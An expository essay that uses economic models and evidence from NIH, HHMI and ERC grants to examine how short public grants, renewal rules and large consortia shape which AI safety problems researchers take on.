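# How short public grants and large consortia shape AI safety research

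## Grants, consortia and long-horizon safety problems

A research grant is money that a funder awards, usually after a competition, for a specified project over a fixed time. AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems trustworthy and keep them from causing harm. Public grants for this research often last one to three years. In Europe, much of this money goes to consortia, which are groups of institutions that receive one award and divide the work.

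Funders have sensible reasons for using short grants and large consortia. An end date lets them stop paying for failed work, and a consortium can combine skills that no single laboratory has. The worry is about long-horizon problems, which are likely to take longer than one ordinary grant to produce useful results. A researcher who must find new money in two years may prefer a question that can be answered by then, and a dozen partners who have to agree on a plan may settle on a cautious one.

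### The life of a grant

SAFEXPLAIN, a European project on AI in cars, trains and satellites, is a fairly typical case. Engineers in those industries have to certify their software, which requires programs that behave predictably and can pass or fail a test. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, meet these requirements poorly because they learn their behaviour from data. On CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, the partners describe a plan to build networks whose decisions engineers can explain and trace. The plan includes three research centres to supply the expertise and one case study per industry.

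The European Commission set conditions on the research before teams applied. SAFEXPLAIN almost certainly answered the topic that CORDIS lists as *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, since the project's handbook, also on CORDIS, covers coordination duties that the Commission imposed under that topic. Applicants had to pick one of five research areas, show the relevance of their science through real uses, and include indicators of progress. The Commission strongly encouraged them to team up with European companies. It also specified that projects should end at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 to 5, on a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in use). Levels 4 and 5 mean roughly that a technology works in the laboratory and then in realistic conditions, so a team that wanted to spend three years on theory alone had little reason to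 apply.

The call opened on 22 June 2021 and closed on 21 October, according to a CERN listing with the same title. The Spanish university URJC listed an expected EU contribution of about €4 million per project. RISE, the Swedish institute that brought AI expertise to SAFEXPLAIN, lists it as a three-year project with a total budget of €3.7 million.

After the deadline, outside experts score the proposals. In Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, 54% of proposals reach the minimum score and the budget covers 30% of those, for an overall success rate of 16.4%, as SwissCore reported in *Horizon Europe will be continued post-2028*. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) tells applicants to allow eight months from deadline to funding, with five for evaluation and three for signing one agreement with the funder and another among the partners. That schedule assumes no delays. The news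 service Science|Business reported that the actual average is 273 days and that nearly six in ten grants miss the eight-month target.

At that average pace, a team that applied in October 2021 would sign its grant agreement in late July 2022 and finish three years later. The full cycle, from the call for proposals to the end of the award, takes about 49 months, of which 36 are funded. The Commission therefore settled the wording of this topic more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and projects under it were due to run into 2025. A three-year grant can be too slow for a fast-moving problem as well as too short for a deep one.

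After signing, the partners hire staff and begin reporting. SAFEXPLAIN's documents include a management plan, with procedures for governance, monitoring and internal communication, as well as technical reports on specification, traceability and robustness. Many projects also have milestones, results or steps agreed in advance, and payment or continuation may depend on them. *Listening to Beneficiaries* (2026), from Portugal's innovation agency ANI, summarises 149 responses to the agency's survey of people who work with Horizon Europe grants. Respondents wanted simpler implementation and more time for research, but not fewer controls.

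The table gives a rough estimate of how much time is available to one researcher hired on a three-year award. The figures for hiring, reporting and proposal writing are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Months | One new application | Four new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the award | 36 | 36 |
| Hiring takes six months | −6 | −6 |
| Reporting and project meetings take 5% of the rest | −1.5 | −1.5 |
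| Each application takes four months at half time | −2 | −8 |
| Left for research | 26.5 | 20.5 |

The second column accounts for the success rate. If every application had an independent 16.4% chance, a team would need four of them for a slightly better than even chance of at least one award. Strong teams do better than average, and senior staff write many of the applications. A group that already has its staff loses no time to hiring. The estimate could easily be off by several months either way.

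The timing of the next application probably matters more than the total. If it takes 273 days to get from deadline to signature, a team that wants a new contract signed by month 36 must apply by month 27. Someone who joined at the end of month 6 has then had 21 months to produce something that will impress reviewers, or less if the team starts writing the application early. In a two-stage call, applicants send an outline before the full proposal. The EU is cutting the time to grant for these calls from 17 months to 14, according to DZS (2026), the Czech agency for international education and research. Even at 14 months, the outline is due by month 22.

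### Novelty and risk

Novelty and risk are different qualities, though debates about funding often treat them as one. Novelty is how far a piece of research differs from earlier work, for example by combining ideas that nobody had combined before. Risk is how widely a project's possible results vary, including the chance that it yields nothing.

Giving a language model a memory test from child psychology for the first time is novel but quite safe, because the team will have something to publish however the model scores. Spending three years on a well-known mathematical conjecture with standard tools is very risky, though not very novel.

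Risk looks different to the funder and the researcher. Suppose one project is certain to yield a result worth 1 unit, while another has a one-in-ten chance of yielding a result worth 10 units and otherwise yields nothing. Both are worth 1 unit on average. A funder with a hundred of the risky projects can expect about ten successes, so its overall risk is small. A researcher with only one of them has a 90% chance of having no result to show in the next grant application.

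The distinction between novelty and risk also affects how to read the evidence. Reviewers and statisticians can judge novelty by comparing a proposal or paper with earlier work. They can judge risk only from how much results vary across many projects, including failures, which rarely appear in journals. A study that finds less novelty under short grants therefore does not show that researchers took fewer risks.

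### Short and long problems in AI safety

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), divides technical AI safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, developing systems that are trustworthy by design, and controlling them after release through monitoring and intervention. It mainly covers general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) defines the field more broadly. It reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found up to November 2023, and the largest group deals with noisy data and unusual inputs, problems that have long concerned engineers. SAFEXPLAIN belongs to this broader field.

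Much AI safety research fits within a short grant. In a few months, a small team can build a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, or an evaluation, which tests a particular model for a dangerous ability or tendency. Researchers who study attacks look for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model or add a filter to block them. A failed defence is still publishable because the next team will want to know how it failed.

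Other work has no such natural stopping points. Before anyone can prove that a system is safe, someone must define "safe" precisely enough for a proof. Song and colleagues call this definition of the desired behaviour the specification. They distinguish verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

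Formal verification is the strictest way to check that a system meets a written specification. It uses a mathematical proof, which a computer checks. For example, a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs on an ordinary computer, far too many to test. A proof needs only two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the function returns the first; otherwise it returns the second. In both cases the result is one of the inputs and is no smaller than the other, as the specification requires.

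Now suppose the engineer had specified only that the result must be no smaller than either input. A program that always returns the largest number the machine can store would provably meet that specification but be useless. The gap is easy to spot in a function this small. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for "this assistant will not help a user cause serious harm", and it is hard to say how many years that would take or what a partial result would look like.

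Neural network verification is a related technique for proving that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a given set. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the output of a toy network never exceeds 1. The network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes *x* − *y*, the other computes *y* − *x*, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the two units.

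The quick method tracks the range of each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. The proof fails even though the claim is true, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can never both be positive. The exact method splits the problem into two cases. When *x* is at least *y*, the second unit is 0 and the output is *x* − *y*, which cannot exceed 1. When *y* is larger, the same reasoning applies with *x* and *y* swapped, which completes the proof. But every unit that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so a hundred such units could produce about 10³⁰ cases. Practical tools combine the two methods and rule out most cases early. Even so, a large language model is far larger than this example, and the engineer would still need a specification for it.

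A 2026 LessWrong post, *A genealogy of AI safety*, offers weak evidence that money may have moved away from slower work. In its table of 323 events in the field's history, such as new organisations and milestone papers, the share classed as "foundations and strategy" falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. However, the early figure rests on nine events, the category mixes mathematics with forecasting and philosophy, and the search covered recent years much more thoroughly. The post attributes the decline to abstract theory no longer convincing donors once large neural networks became dominant, a cause unrelated to the length of grants.

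AI may also be changing which problems are too long for a short grant. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported the AI company Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI systems can do much of the proving, a problem that once needed twenty years of one person's work might fit into one grant. This would help less with problems where the hard part is deciding what to prove.

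### Who pays for AI safety research

Companies, philanthropists and governments all pay for safety research, and nobody publishes figures that cover all three on the same basis.

Company spending is the hardest to see. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included a breakdown of how it used its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned, as IT之家 also reported, that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share does not measure total effort. Some companies also support outside research. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits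 per project, according to *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

There is an economic reason not to leave safety research entirely to companies. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers spend too little on it because they bear large upfront costs while much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and in September 2026 it was on track for more than $1 billion that year, as it announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The entries in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of donors kept by the funding platform Manifund, add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many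 of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one fund gives to another.

Private grants do not necessarily last longer than public ones. Coefficient Giving's recent awards include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Private funders can act much faster, though. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. That is a showcase example, and approval comes before a signed contract, but the gap between 12 days and 273 is still large.

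The sources disagree about government funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* claims that it overtook philanthropy around 2023. The post lists about $309 million from five public funders in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia, over all years to June 2026, but it includes only grants that could be itemised and leaves out donors' totals. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures put philanthropy well ahead in 2026, at least for research on general-purpose AI. A wider definition of safety would add European projects like SAFEXPLAIN to the government total, and perhaps part of the national AI programmes that the EU's pandemic recovery fund has paid for.

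Government research funds can also include company money. Britain's Alignment Project, a fund that the government's AI Security Institute runs, awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute says researchers can receive up to £1 million.

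### Why so much evidence comes from other sciences

Hardly any research compares funding designs within AI safety. The field is young, and many of its public programmes have not yet completed their first awards. Funders also do not assign long and short grants at random. If a laboratory with five years of flexible money does better work than one with eighteen months, the money may be the reason, or the funder may have picked the better laboratory. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, since a much-cited benchmark may do nothing to make a system safer.

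Most of the stronger studies come from biomedicine and other established sciences. Biomedicine has decades of records and thousands of similar grants whose results researchers can trace through papers and patents, which AI safety lacks. The basic logic of these studies probably applies to AI safety too, because a safety researcher whose contract ends in month 36 faces much the same deadlines as a biologist. But the size of the effects may differ, because biologists wait for cells and animals to grow, while many safety experiments take days on rented computers. A biologist's subject also stays the same for the length of a grant, whereas the model a safety team set out to study may be obsolete before the team's first report is due.

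## What economic theory predicts about deadlines and risk-taking

Economists study deadlines and rewards with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal cannot fully observe. A funder and a researcher have roughly this relationship. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) built such a model with company managers in mind, and several later writers on science funding have drawn on it.

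### A known method and an untried one

Manso's agent works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent can use a known method, try a new one or secretly do nothing. Everybody knows how often the known method succeeds. The new one is less likely to work on the first attempt, but a single success makes it look better than the known one. Manso calls sticking with the known method exploitation. Exploration means trying the new method first, keeping it if it works and going back to the known one if it doesn't.

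Suppose a grant lasts three years, with invented numbers for illustration. The known method succeeds in half of all years. The new method has a 30% chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds every year; otherwise it never does. The table gives the researcher's expected number of successes with no review and with a review that ends the grant if year one was a failure.

| Plan | No review | Failure in year one ends the grant |
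|---|---|---|
| Known method throughout | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.0 |
| New method first | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.6 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |

Without a review, exploring a new method is worth more than using the known one (1.6 versus 1.5), because a researcher whose new method fails still has two years to use the known one. With a review, that researcher loses those two years. The review also lowers the value of using the known method, but by less, so the known method is now worth more (1.0 versus 0.9).

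A funder could give the remaining two years to another team, so the money wouldn't be lost. Suppose that team uses the known method and adds one expected success. The funder then gets 1.6 successes if the original researcher explores and 1.5 if the researcher plays safe, as before. But the researcher counts only successes under their own grant, so they play safe and the funder gets 1.5. Azoulay and Li (2020), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, advise funders to treat their grants as a portfolio and accept that many single projects will fail. That is hard to do if the researchers can't risk failing.

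The length of the grant matters even without a review. Let *q* be the chance that the new method is sound and *N* the number of years. Exploring reduces expected successes in year one by 0.5 − *q*. If the method is sound, it adds half a success in each of the remaining *N* − 1 years. Exploring is therefore worthwhile when 0.5*q*(*N* − 1) exceeds 0.5 − *q*, which simplifies to *q* > 1/(*N* + 1). With a one-year grant, a new method is worth trying only if its chance of being sound is above 50%. The threshold falls to 33% for two years, 25% for three and 9% for ten.

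A "year" in this calculation stands for the time it takes to find out whether a method works. A safety team that can test an idea in three months gets twelve attempts from a three-year grant, so an idea with a 10% chance of working is worth trying. If each test takes eighteen months, as it might in theoretical work, the same grant allows two attempts and the threshold is back at 33%. This is probably the main reason to expect short grants to harm some kinds of AI safety research more than others.

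Manso also points out that a team should explore more than a lone worker, because every member benefits from a discovery. With the numbers above, a lone researcher on a two-year grant should choose the safe approach, which gives 1.0 expected successes against 0.95 from exploring. If two consortium partners share what they learn, one of them should explore, which raises their expected total from 2.0 to 2.1. But the explorer can expect only 0.95 successes, while the partner who waits can expect 1.15. If the funder judges each partner on its own milestones, each will want the other to explore.

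### Paying for exploration

Manso then derives the cheapest contract that gets the agent to explore. Ordinary pay for performance is enough to motivate exploitation. To motivate exploration, the principal should pay nothing for an early success, since the known method produces early successes more often. The agent earns most of the reward for two successes in a row, and some for a success that follows an early failure.

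Sometimes the principal should even pay for early failure. In the illustration, an explorer fails in year one with probability 70% and a cautious researcher with probability 50%, so exploring makes early failure 1.4 times as likely but two successes in a row only 1.2 times as likely (30% against 25%). Early failure is therefore stronger evidence of exploration than two successes are, and if the known method is tempting enough, the cheapest contract includes a payment for it. A success followed by a failure earns nothing, and in the illustration only the known method can produce that sequence. Because a payment for failure also attracts people who would rather do nothing, the principal has to combine it with a large reward for later success.

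Manso finds that if the principal can promise pay for only one period at a time, a series of short contracts motivates exploitation as well as a long contract does. Short contracts always cost more when the goal is exploration, and no series of them will work if the new method takes enough extra effort. The threat of dismissal discourages both idleness and exploration, so it helps when the agent is mainly tempted to slack off and does harm when the agent is mainly tempted to play safe.

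Researchers who aren't punished for early failure still need to know about it. If the researcher in the illustration never learned that year one had failed, they would keep using a useless method, and the expected number of successes would fall from 1.6 to 0.9. Manso concludes that a principal who can judge progress better than the agent must share that judgement to make exploration work. A funder could pay outsiders to attack a safety method after a year and give the team the results, without putting the rest of the grant at risk.

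Grants differ from Manso's contracts because funders pay in advance and rarely offer bonuses. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) suggests that longer grants could provide tolerance for failure, and that access to future grants could reward success. It describes a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which the funder gives every newcomer one grant and afterwards supports only people who delivered. Researchers who expect to have more good ideas then work hard to stay eligible, and the others drop out after one award.

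Maurer and Scotchmer's argument for short grants with renewal is respectable, but it assumes that the funder can see whether the researcher worked. A funder who sees only results will also drop people who worked hard on something that failed. Deadlines have a similar justification, because without one a researcher could spend the money on something else indefinitely and blame the lack of results on bad luck.

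### When nobody can see the effort

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to whole scientific careers. The principal is the scientific community, which hands out jobs, money and prestige. It can see publications, but not how hard someone worked or how risky their project was, so it can't tell whether a researcher with nothing to publish tried something bold or was lazy.

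To encourage effort, the scientific community has to give larger rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't. This penalises risky projects, which are more likely to produce nothing publishable. The community could offset this with very large rewards for major discoveries, but then a scientist's livelihood would depend heavily on luck. Since scientists largely set their own rules, they choose a more even distribution of rewards and get more cautious science.

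In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a project has a risk *r* between 0 and 1. With full effort, it yields a publishable result with probability 1 − *r*, and a publishable result is worth *r* on average. The expected value is therefore *r*(1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *r* is one half. Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, both risk and effort fall, and the average value drops to about 0.203, a loss of 19%. The size of the loss depends on the chosen formulas. The direction is more robust, though they prove it only for the case in which effort affects the chance of publishing and not the quality of the result.

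If the community could observe effort, it could pay everyone who did the work, whatever the outcome, and the problem would disappear even if risk stayed hidden. While a research grant lasts, it pays the salary whether or not the experiment works, so the pressure comes from the next application. Gross and Bergstrom note that even funders with special programmes for risky research still ask applicants what they produced with earlier grants.

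They treat researchers as identical and give each of them a single project, whereas a real laboratory can run a safe project alongside a risky one. They also exclude space missions and particle physics, where huge teams work in plain view. A European consortium probably falls in between, because partners see much of each other's work but a young researcher's next employer will mostly see the publications.

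In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry questions whether effort has to be so hidden, since line managers could track and reward it. He also objects to the assumption that an unpublishable result is worth nothing, because other teams may waste time repeating the failure. In AI safety, for example, a team might retry a defence that another team had already found to fail. Curry would supplement competitive funding with a guaranteed ten-year base, enough for one postdoc or technician.

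Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community of laboratories over 1,000 rounds. Laboratories that take risks are less likely to earn credit, so cautious ones can come to dominate. Larger rewards for successful risky work make risk-taking more likely to spread. If this happens in AI safety, a few generous grants won't change much while hiring and later funding still favour people with a steady record.

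### A test with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's idea in the laboratory, with 379 people in the main experiments. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, recipe and colour. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The school was the most profitable location, but a player who moved there had to change at least two other choices substantially just to match the old strategy's profit, so early attempts were likely to earn less.

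The researchers randomly assigned the pay schemes. In two of them, the game ended after ten rounds if a player had earned less than 800 francs, the experiment's currency.

| Pay scheme | Players | Early choices away from the business district | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 82% | 80% |
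| The same, with possible early end | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People paid only for profits after the first ten rounds explored most, as Manso's model predicts. They also made the highest average profit per round, 111 francs, compared with 102 for people on a fixed wage and 96 for people paid a share of all profits. Failure didn't reduce the pay of people on a fixed wage either, but they spent less time on each decision and kept poorer notes. So not penalising early failure worked best when combined with a reward for later success.

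The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit. The figures for finishing at the school leave out players whose game ended early, but the threat still had a clear effect when Ederer and Manso compared all players' choices after ten rounds. In that comparison, the advantage of the 250-franc payment was no longer statistically significant. Players could reach 800 francs without leaving the business district, and Ederer and Manso say their prediction depends on this. If only a new method could have passed the review, the threat might have encouraged exploration.

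A smaller experiment closely resembled the three-year illustration. In a two-round game, thirty people chose between a mountain that yielded gold half the time and an uncertain one that would either always yield gold or never do so, with known odds. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of always yielding gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first if they earned a share of the second round only, compared with 9 if they earned a share of both. When the chance was 5%, the principal earned more by paying for both rounds, so tolerating failure hurts the funder if a new idea is very unlikely to work.

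These experiments are good evidence that the timing of rewards can change what people try, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in AI safety. The lemonade sessions lasted about an hour, players saw their profits after every round, and nobody's career was at stake.

### Can a chain of short grants do the same job?

In his essay on science funding, *Fund People, not Projects V* (Nintil, 2021), José Luis Ricón argues that long projects don't necessarily need long grants. The Human Genome Project took more than a decade but produced results throughout, and the Apollo programme was demonstrating rockets within two years. Ricón can't think of a long project that outsiders couldn't assess along the way. He therefore suggests a series of shorter grants with milestones, so that funders can expand, cut or stop the work as they learn more. Funders must then decide how far apart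 to set the milestones.

Advocates of long funding cite Max Planck, who took about 20 years to conclude that energy comes in discrete packets. Ricón replies that Planck spent those years on a series of ordinary projects that he could have explained to a panel, rather than on one secret problem, and eventually came across an important question. Ricón also found no counterexamples, but that is weaker evidence, because a project that nobody could assess may never have got the money to become famous.

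His better objection is that the principal in Manso's model judges only successes and failures, whereas a real funder can read interim reports. Manso does discuss a version in which the principal also sees a noisy signal of what the agent did. The principal then pays partly for the work and partly for the results, and relies more on the work as the signal gets clearer. The case for chained grants therefore depends on how well a reviewer can tell good work from bad before the project succeeds.

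Whether short grants can support a long project also depends on how they are renewed. A nine-year project funded by three-year grants needs two renewals. If a team that meets its milestones has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has a 64% chance of being funded for all nine years. If it has to win an open competition each time, at Horizon Europe's average success rate of 16.4%, the chance is under 3%. One researcher also told the US National Science Foundation that renewals often arrive too late to keep paying the student who was doing the work.

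Ricón recognises a related problem with projects whose first stage is unimpressive. A biologist might need five years to make a cheaper device for reading chemical marks on DNA, and five more to use it for something exciting. Reviewers who see only the device may not renew the grant. Ricón proposes that the researcher present the whole programme at the start, and that the funder guarantee the second stage if the first succeeds.

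For example, a team might have six years to prove that a surgical robot's software never moves its arm outside set limits. The team splits the proof into 300 lemmas, smaller statements that together imply the result, and proves 90 of them in the first eighteen months. A reviewer can confirm this by running the proof checker, without trusting the team, and is unlikely to mistake 90 checked proofs for idleness. Even finding that a lemma is false is useful, because it may expose a bug in the software.

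A chain of grants should suit this project well, provided the funder doesn't measure progress only by counting lemmas. A team under pressure would prove the easy ones first, and a team that spent eighteen months building a better proof tool would have none to report. The checker also can't verify that the limits are right for a patient's safety. A better first milestone would be one small component with a complete specification and proof, which would test the whole method early. The funder would also need to be able to revise later milestones, since AI progress can make a plan outdated, as happened with Britain's Safeguarded AI programme.

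Suppose a researcher wants to define deception by an AI system precisely enough to prove theorems about it. After two years she has a notebook of definitions, each ruled out by a counterexample. She may be close to an answer or completely lost. Ricón would say that people who have done similar work can tell whether her failed attempts are sensible ones. That is plausible in an established branch of mathematics, but for a new question in AI safety there may be only a handful of such people, and they may disagree about whether the question is worth asking. Other reviewers will look for publications, so she has a good reason to give up on finding her own definition and prove a minor theorem about someone else's.

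*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) derives the best contract for a two-stage project when only the agent can see intermediate progress. The principal guarantees funding up to a certain date and then asks for a report. If the agent reports progress, they get a fairly short, fixed deadline to finish. If not, the project goes on probation, and the principal ends it at random, at a constant rate, unless the agent reports progress first. Falsely reporting progress is unattractive because it leaves the agent little time to complete both stages.

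A public funder could copy the guaranteed period and the final deadline, but would struggle to defend cancelling grants at random. A larger difficulty is that the theorist has to know when she has made progress. She may not be sure that a definition is right until the theorems follow from it, and by then the project is almost finished.

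## What grant records show about length and renewal

Manso's model predicts that researchers will try more untested methods if they keep their funding after an early failure. The best-known evidence on this from outside laboratory experiments comes from American biomedicine, where two large funders treat failure very differently.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints biologists for several years and gives them wide freedom over what to study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's agency for biomedical research, mostly pays for specific projects, usually through a standard grant called the R01. In another essay on Nintil, Ricón reports that HHMI renews more than 80% of its appointments and gives two more years of funding to anyone it drops. Half of its scientists keep their funding for at least 16 years.

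### Howard Hughes scientists and prize winners

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The study also collected data on 92 holders of longer NIH awards, but its main estimates use the prize winners as the comparison group.

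Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists had published on average 2.28 times as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the prize winners had. To adjust for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from factors such as earlier successful papers, NIH funding and career age, and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like plausible candidates. They then compared how much each group's output changed. For example, using invented numbers, if appointees went from one top paper a year to three while similar prize winners went from one to two, the estimated effect of HHMI would be a 50% rise, on the assumption that the appointees would have reached two papers anyway.

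By this method, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their papers had newer keywords, their topics changed more, and a wider range of journals cited them.

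Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as evidence that appointees took more risks, since merely picking more talented people shouldn't lead to more failures. That is a good argument, but appointees also published 39% more papers overall. If the two estimates are comparable, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35 divided by 1.39 is 0.97), while the share that were great successes grew.

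Ricón suspects the 96% is too high. The economists' model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed, while the HHMI committee could interview candidates and read their papers. He compares the problem to picking fund managers: among those with equally good results over five years, some are skilled and others were lucky, and only the lucky ones later fall back to the average. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline in the later years, as one would expect if more of them had been lucky.

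The economists anticipated much of this. They point out that before the appointments, the two groups worked on equally new topics and had equally broad readerships, and that similar panels choose the prize winners. Universities also nominated the HHMI candidates in those years, so adventurous scientists couldn't apply on their own. Ricón answers that universities know what HHMI likes and will nominate adventurous people. The economists concede that expert judges may be able to spot future pioneers.

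The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96% estimate comes from a version that the economists admit is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. Their alternative gives a 43% increase in top papers, which would still be a very good return for a funder. The evidence that appointees moved to newer topics is weaker. For the age of keywords, the more robust version finds no significant effect, and Ricón calculates that the effect in the other versions is about 0.027 years, or ten days.

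The grant lengths in this comparison are also out of date. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical R01 as a three-year grant because they pooled awards from 1960 to 2002. By Ricón's count, fewer than a tenth of recent R01s are that short, and most run for four or five years. HHMI's standard term is now seven years. The two programs now differ more in what happens when a term ends than in how long it lasts.

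### How renewal treats risk

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines whether NIH was less likely to renew grants for risky projects. The data cover 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015, each running from one competitive decision to the next. NIH renewed 45.2% of the grants in the study. Because researchers disagree about how to measure risk, Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all based on the papers a grant had produced.

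| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between the grant's best and worst papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore the sources it drew on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no other grantee in the same review group had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

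These comparisons control for the investigator's age, citations and earlier funding, among other things, but Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that they are still correlations. A grant may produce one excellent paper and one terrible one because the plan was bold or because a postdoc was careless, and a reviewer who scores it lower could be reacting to the carelessness. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers. These probably include many of the worst failures, so the true penalty may be larger.

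Reviewers may have good reasons to be wary of risky work, but they seem to have held it to a higher standard. If they had applied the same standard to every grant, the risky grants they renewed should have done about as well as the safe ones. Instead, papers from the riskier renewed grants were generally cited more in patents. For extreme outcomes, the pattern reverses after controlling for how productive the first grant was. Investigators who changed direction were also less likely to have their grants renewed, by about the same amount whether or not the original proposal, which NIH had approved, described the change.

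On most measures, the penalty was larger for people on their first R01 or early in their careers, and smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Azoulay and Greenblatt find this hard to defend. A funder knows least about newcomers, so it has the most to learn from letting them try something uncertain. The pattern could matter a good deal in AI safety, where many applicants are probably early in their careers because the field is young.

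Grants with more novel papers were more likely to be renewed, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. A paper counted as novel if it combined topics that had first appeared together in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. A scientist who quickly joined a fashionable new area would therefore score well without taking much risk.

The risk penalty was no smaller at a second or third renewal than at the first, so it can accumulate over a long project. For example, a safe project might have a 50% chance of renewal each time and a risky one 40%, which is close to the gap for extreme outcomes.

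| Renewals needed | Safe project survives | Risky project survives | Risky project's chance relative to the safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 51% |

A twelve-year project needs three renewals if grants last three years, but only one if they last six. The risky project is about half as likely as the safe one to survive three renewals, and four-fifths as likely to survive one. Its disadvantage might also be smaller at a six-year review, because the team has had longer to recover from early failures.

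The calculation assumes that a project stays equally risky throughout and that reviewers of six-year grants are no stricter than reviewers of three-year ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because each decision on a longer grant commits more money.

### Five-year grants at the European Research Council

The EU set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund ambitious basic research by individual scientists. Its grants last up to five years and average about €2 million. Between 2007 and 2013 the ERC received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400. It told its review panels not to avoid risk.

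In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) asked whether the panels for these grants chose people with a history of novel work, and whether the grants made people's later work more novel. The ERC supplied the data, which included rejected applicants, and Veugelers had sat on its governing council until 2018.

Their measure of novelty is based on the journals a paper cites. A paper scores points if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and more if those journals normally belong to very different literatures. For example, a paper on AI oversight might be the first to cite both a journal of auditing and a journal of mathematical logic. The measure doesn't show whether the combination makes sense. It also misses new ideas in papers that cite only the usual journals, as a paper with a completely new proof of a familiar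 theorem might.

Applicants with highly novel papers in their record were less likely to win a grant. This held even among those who had also written some of the most-cited papers in their field, and the penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that the penalty was also larger for applicants outside the top host institutions. It describes the results in terms of novelty, whereas the 2022 version used novelty as a stand-in for risk. The change is an improvement because novelty and risk behaved so differently in the NIH records.

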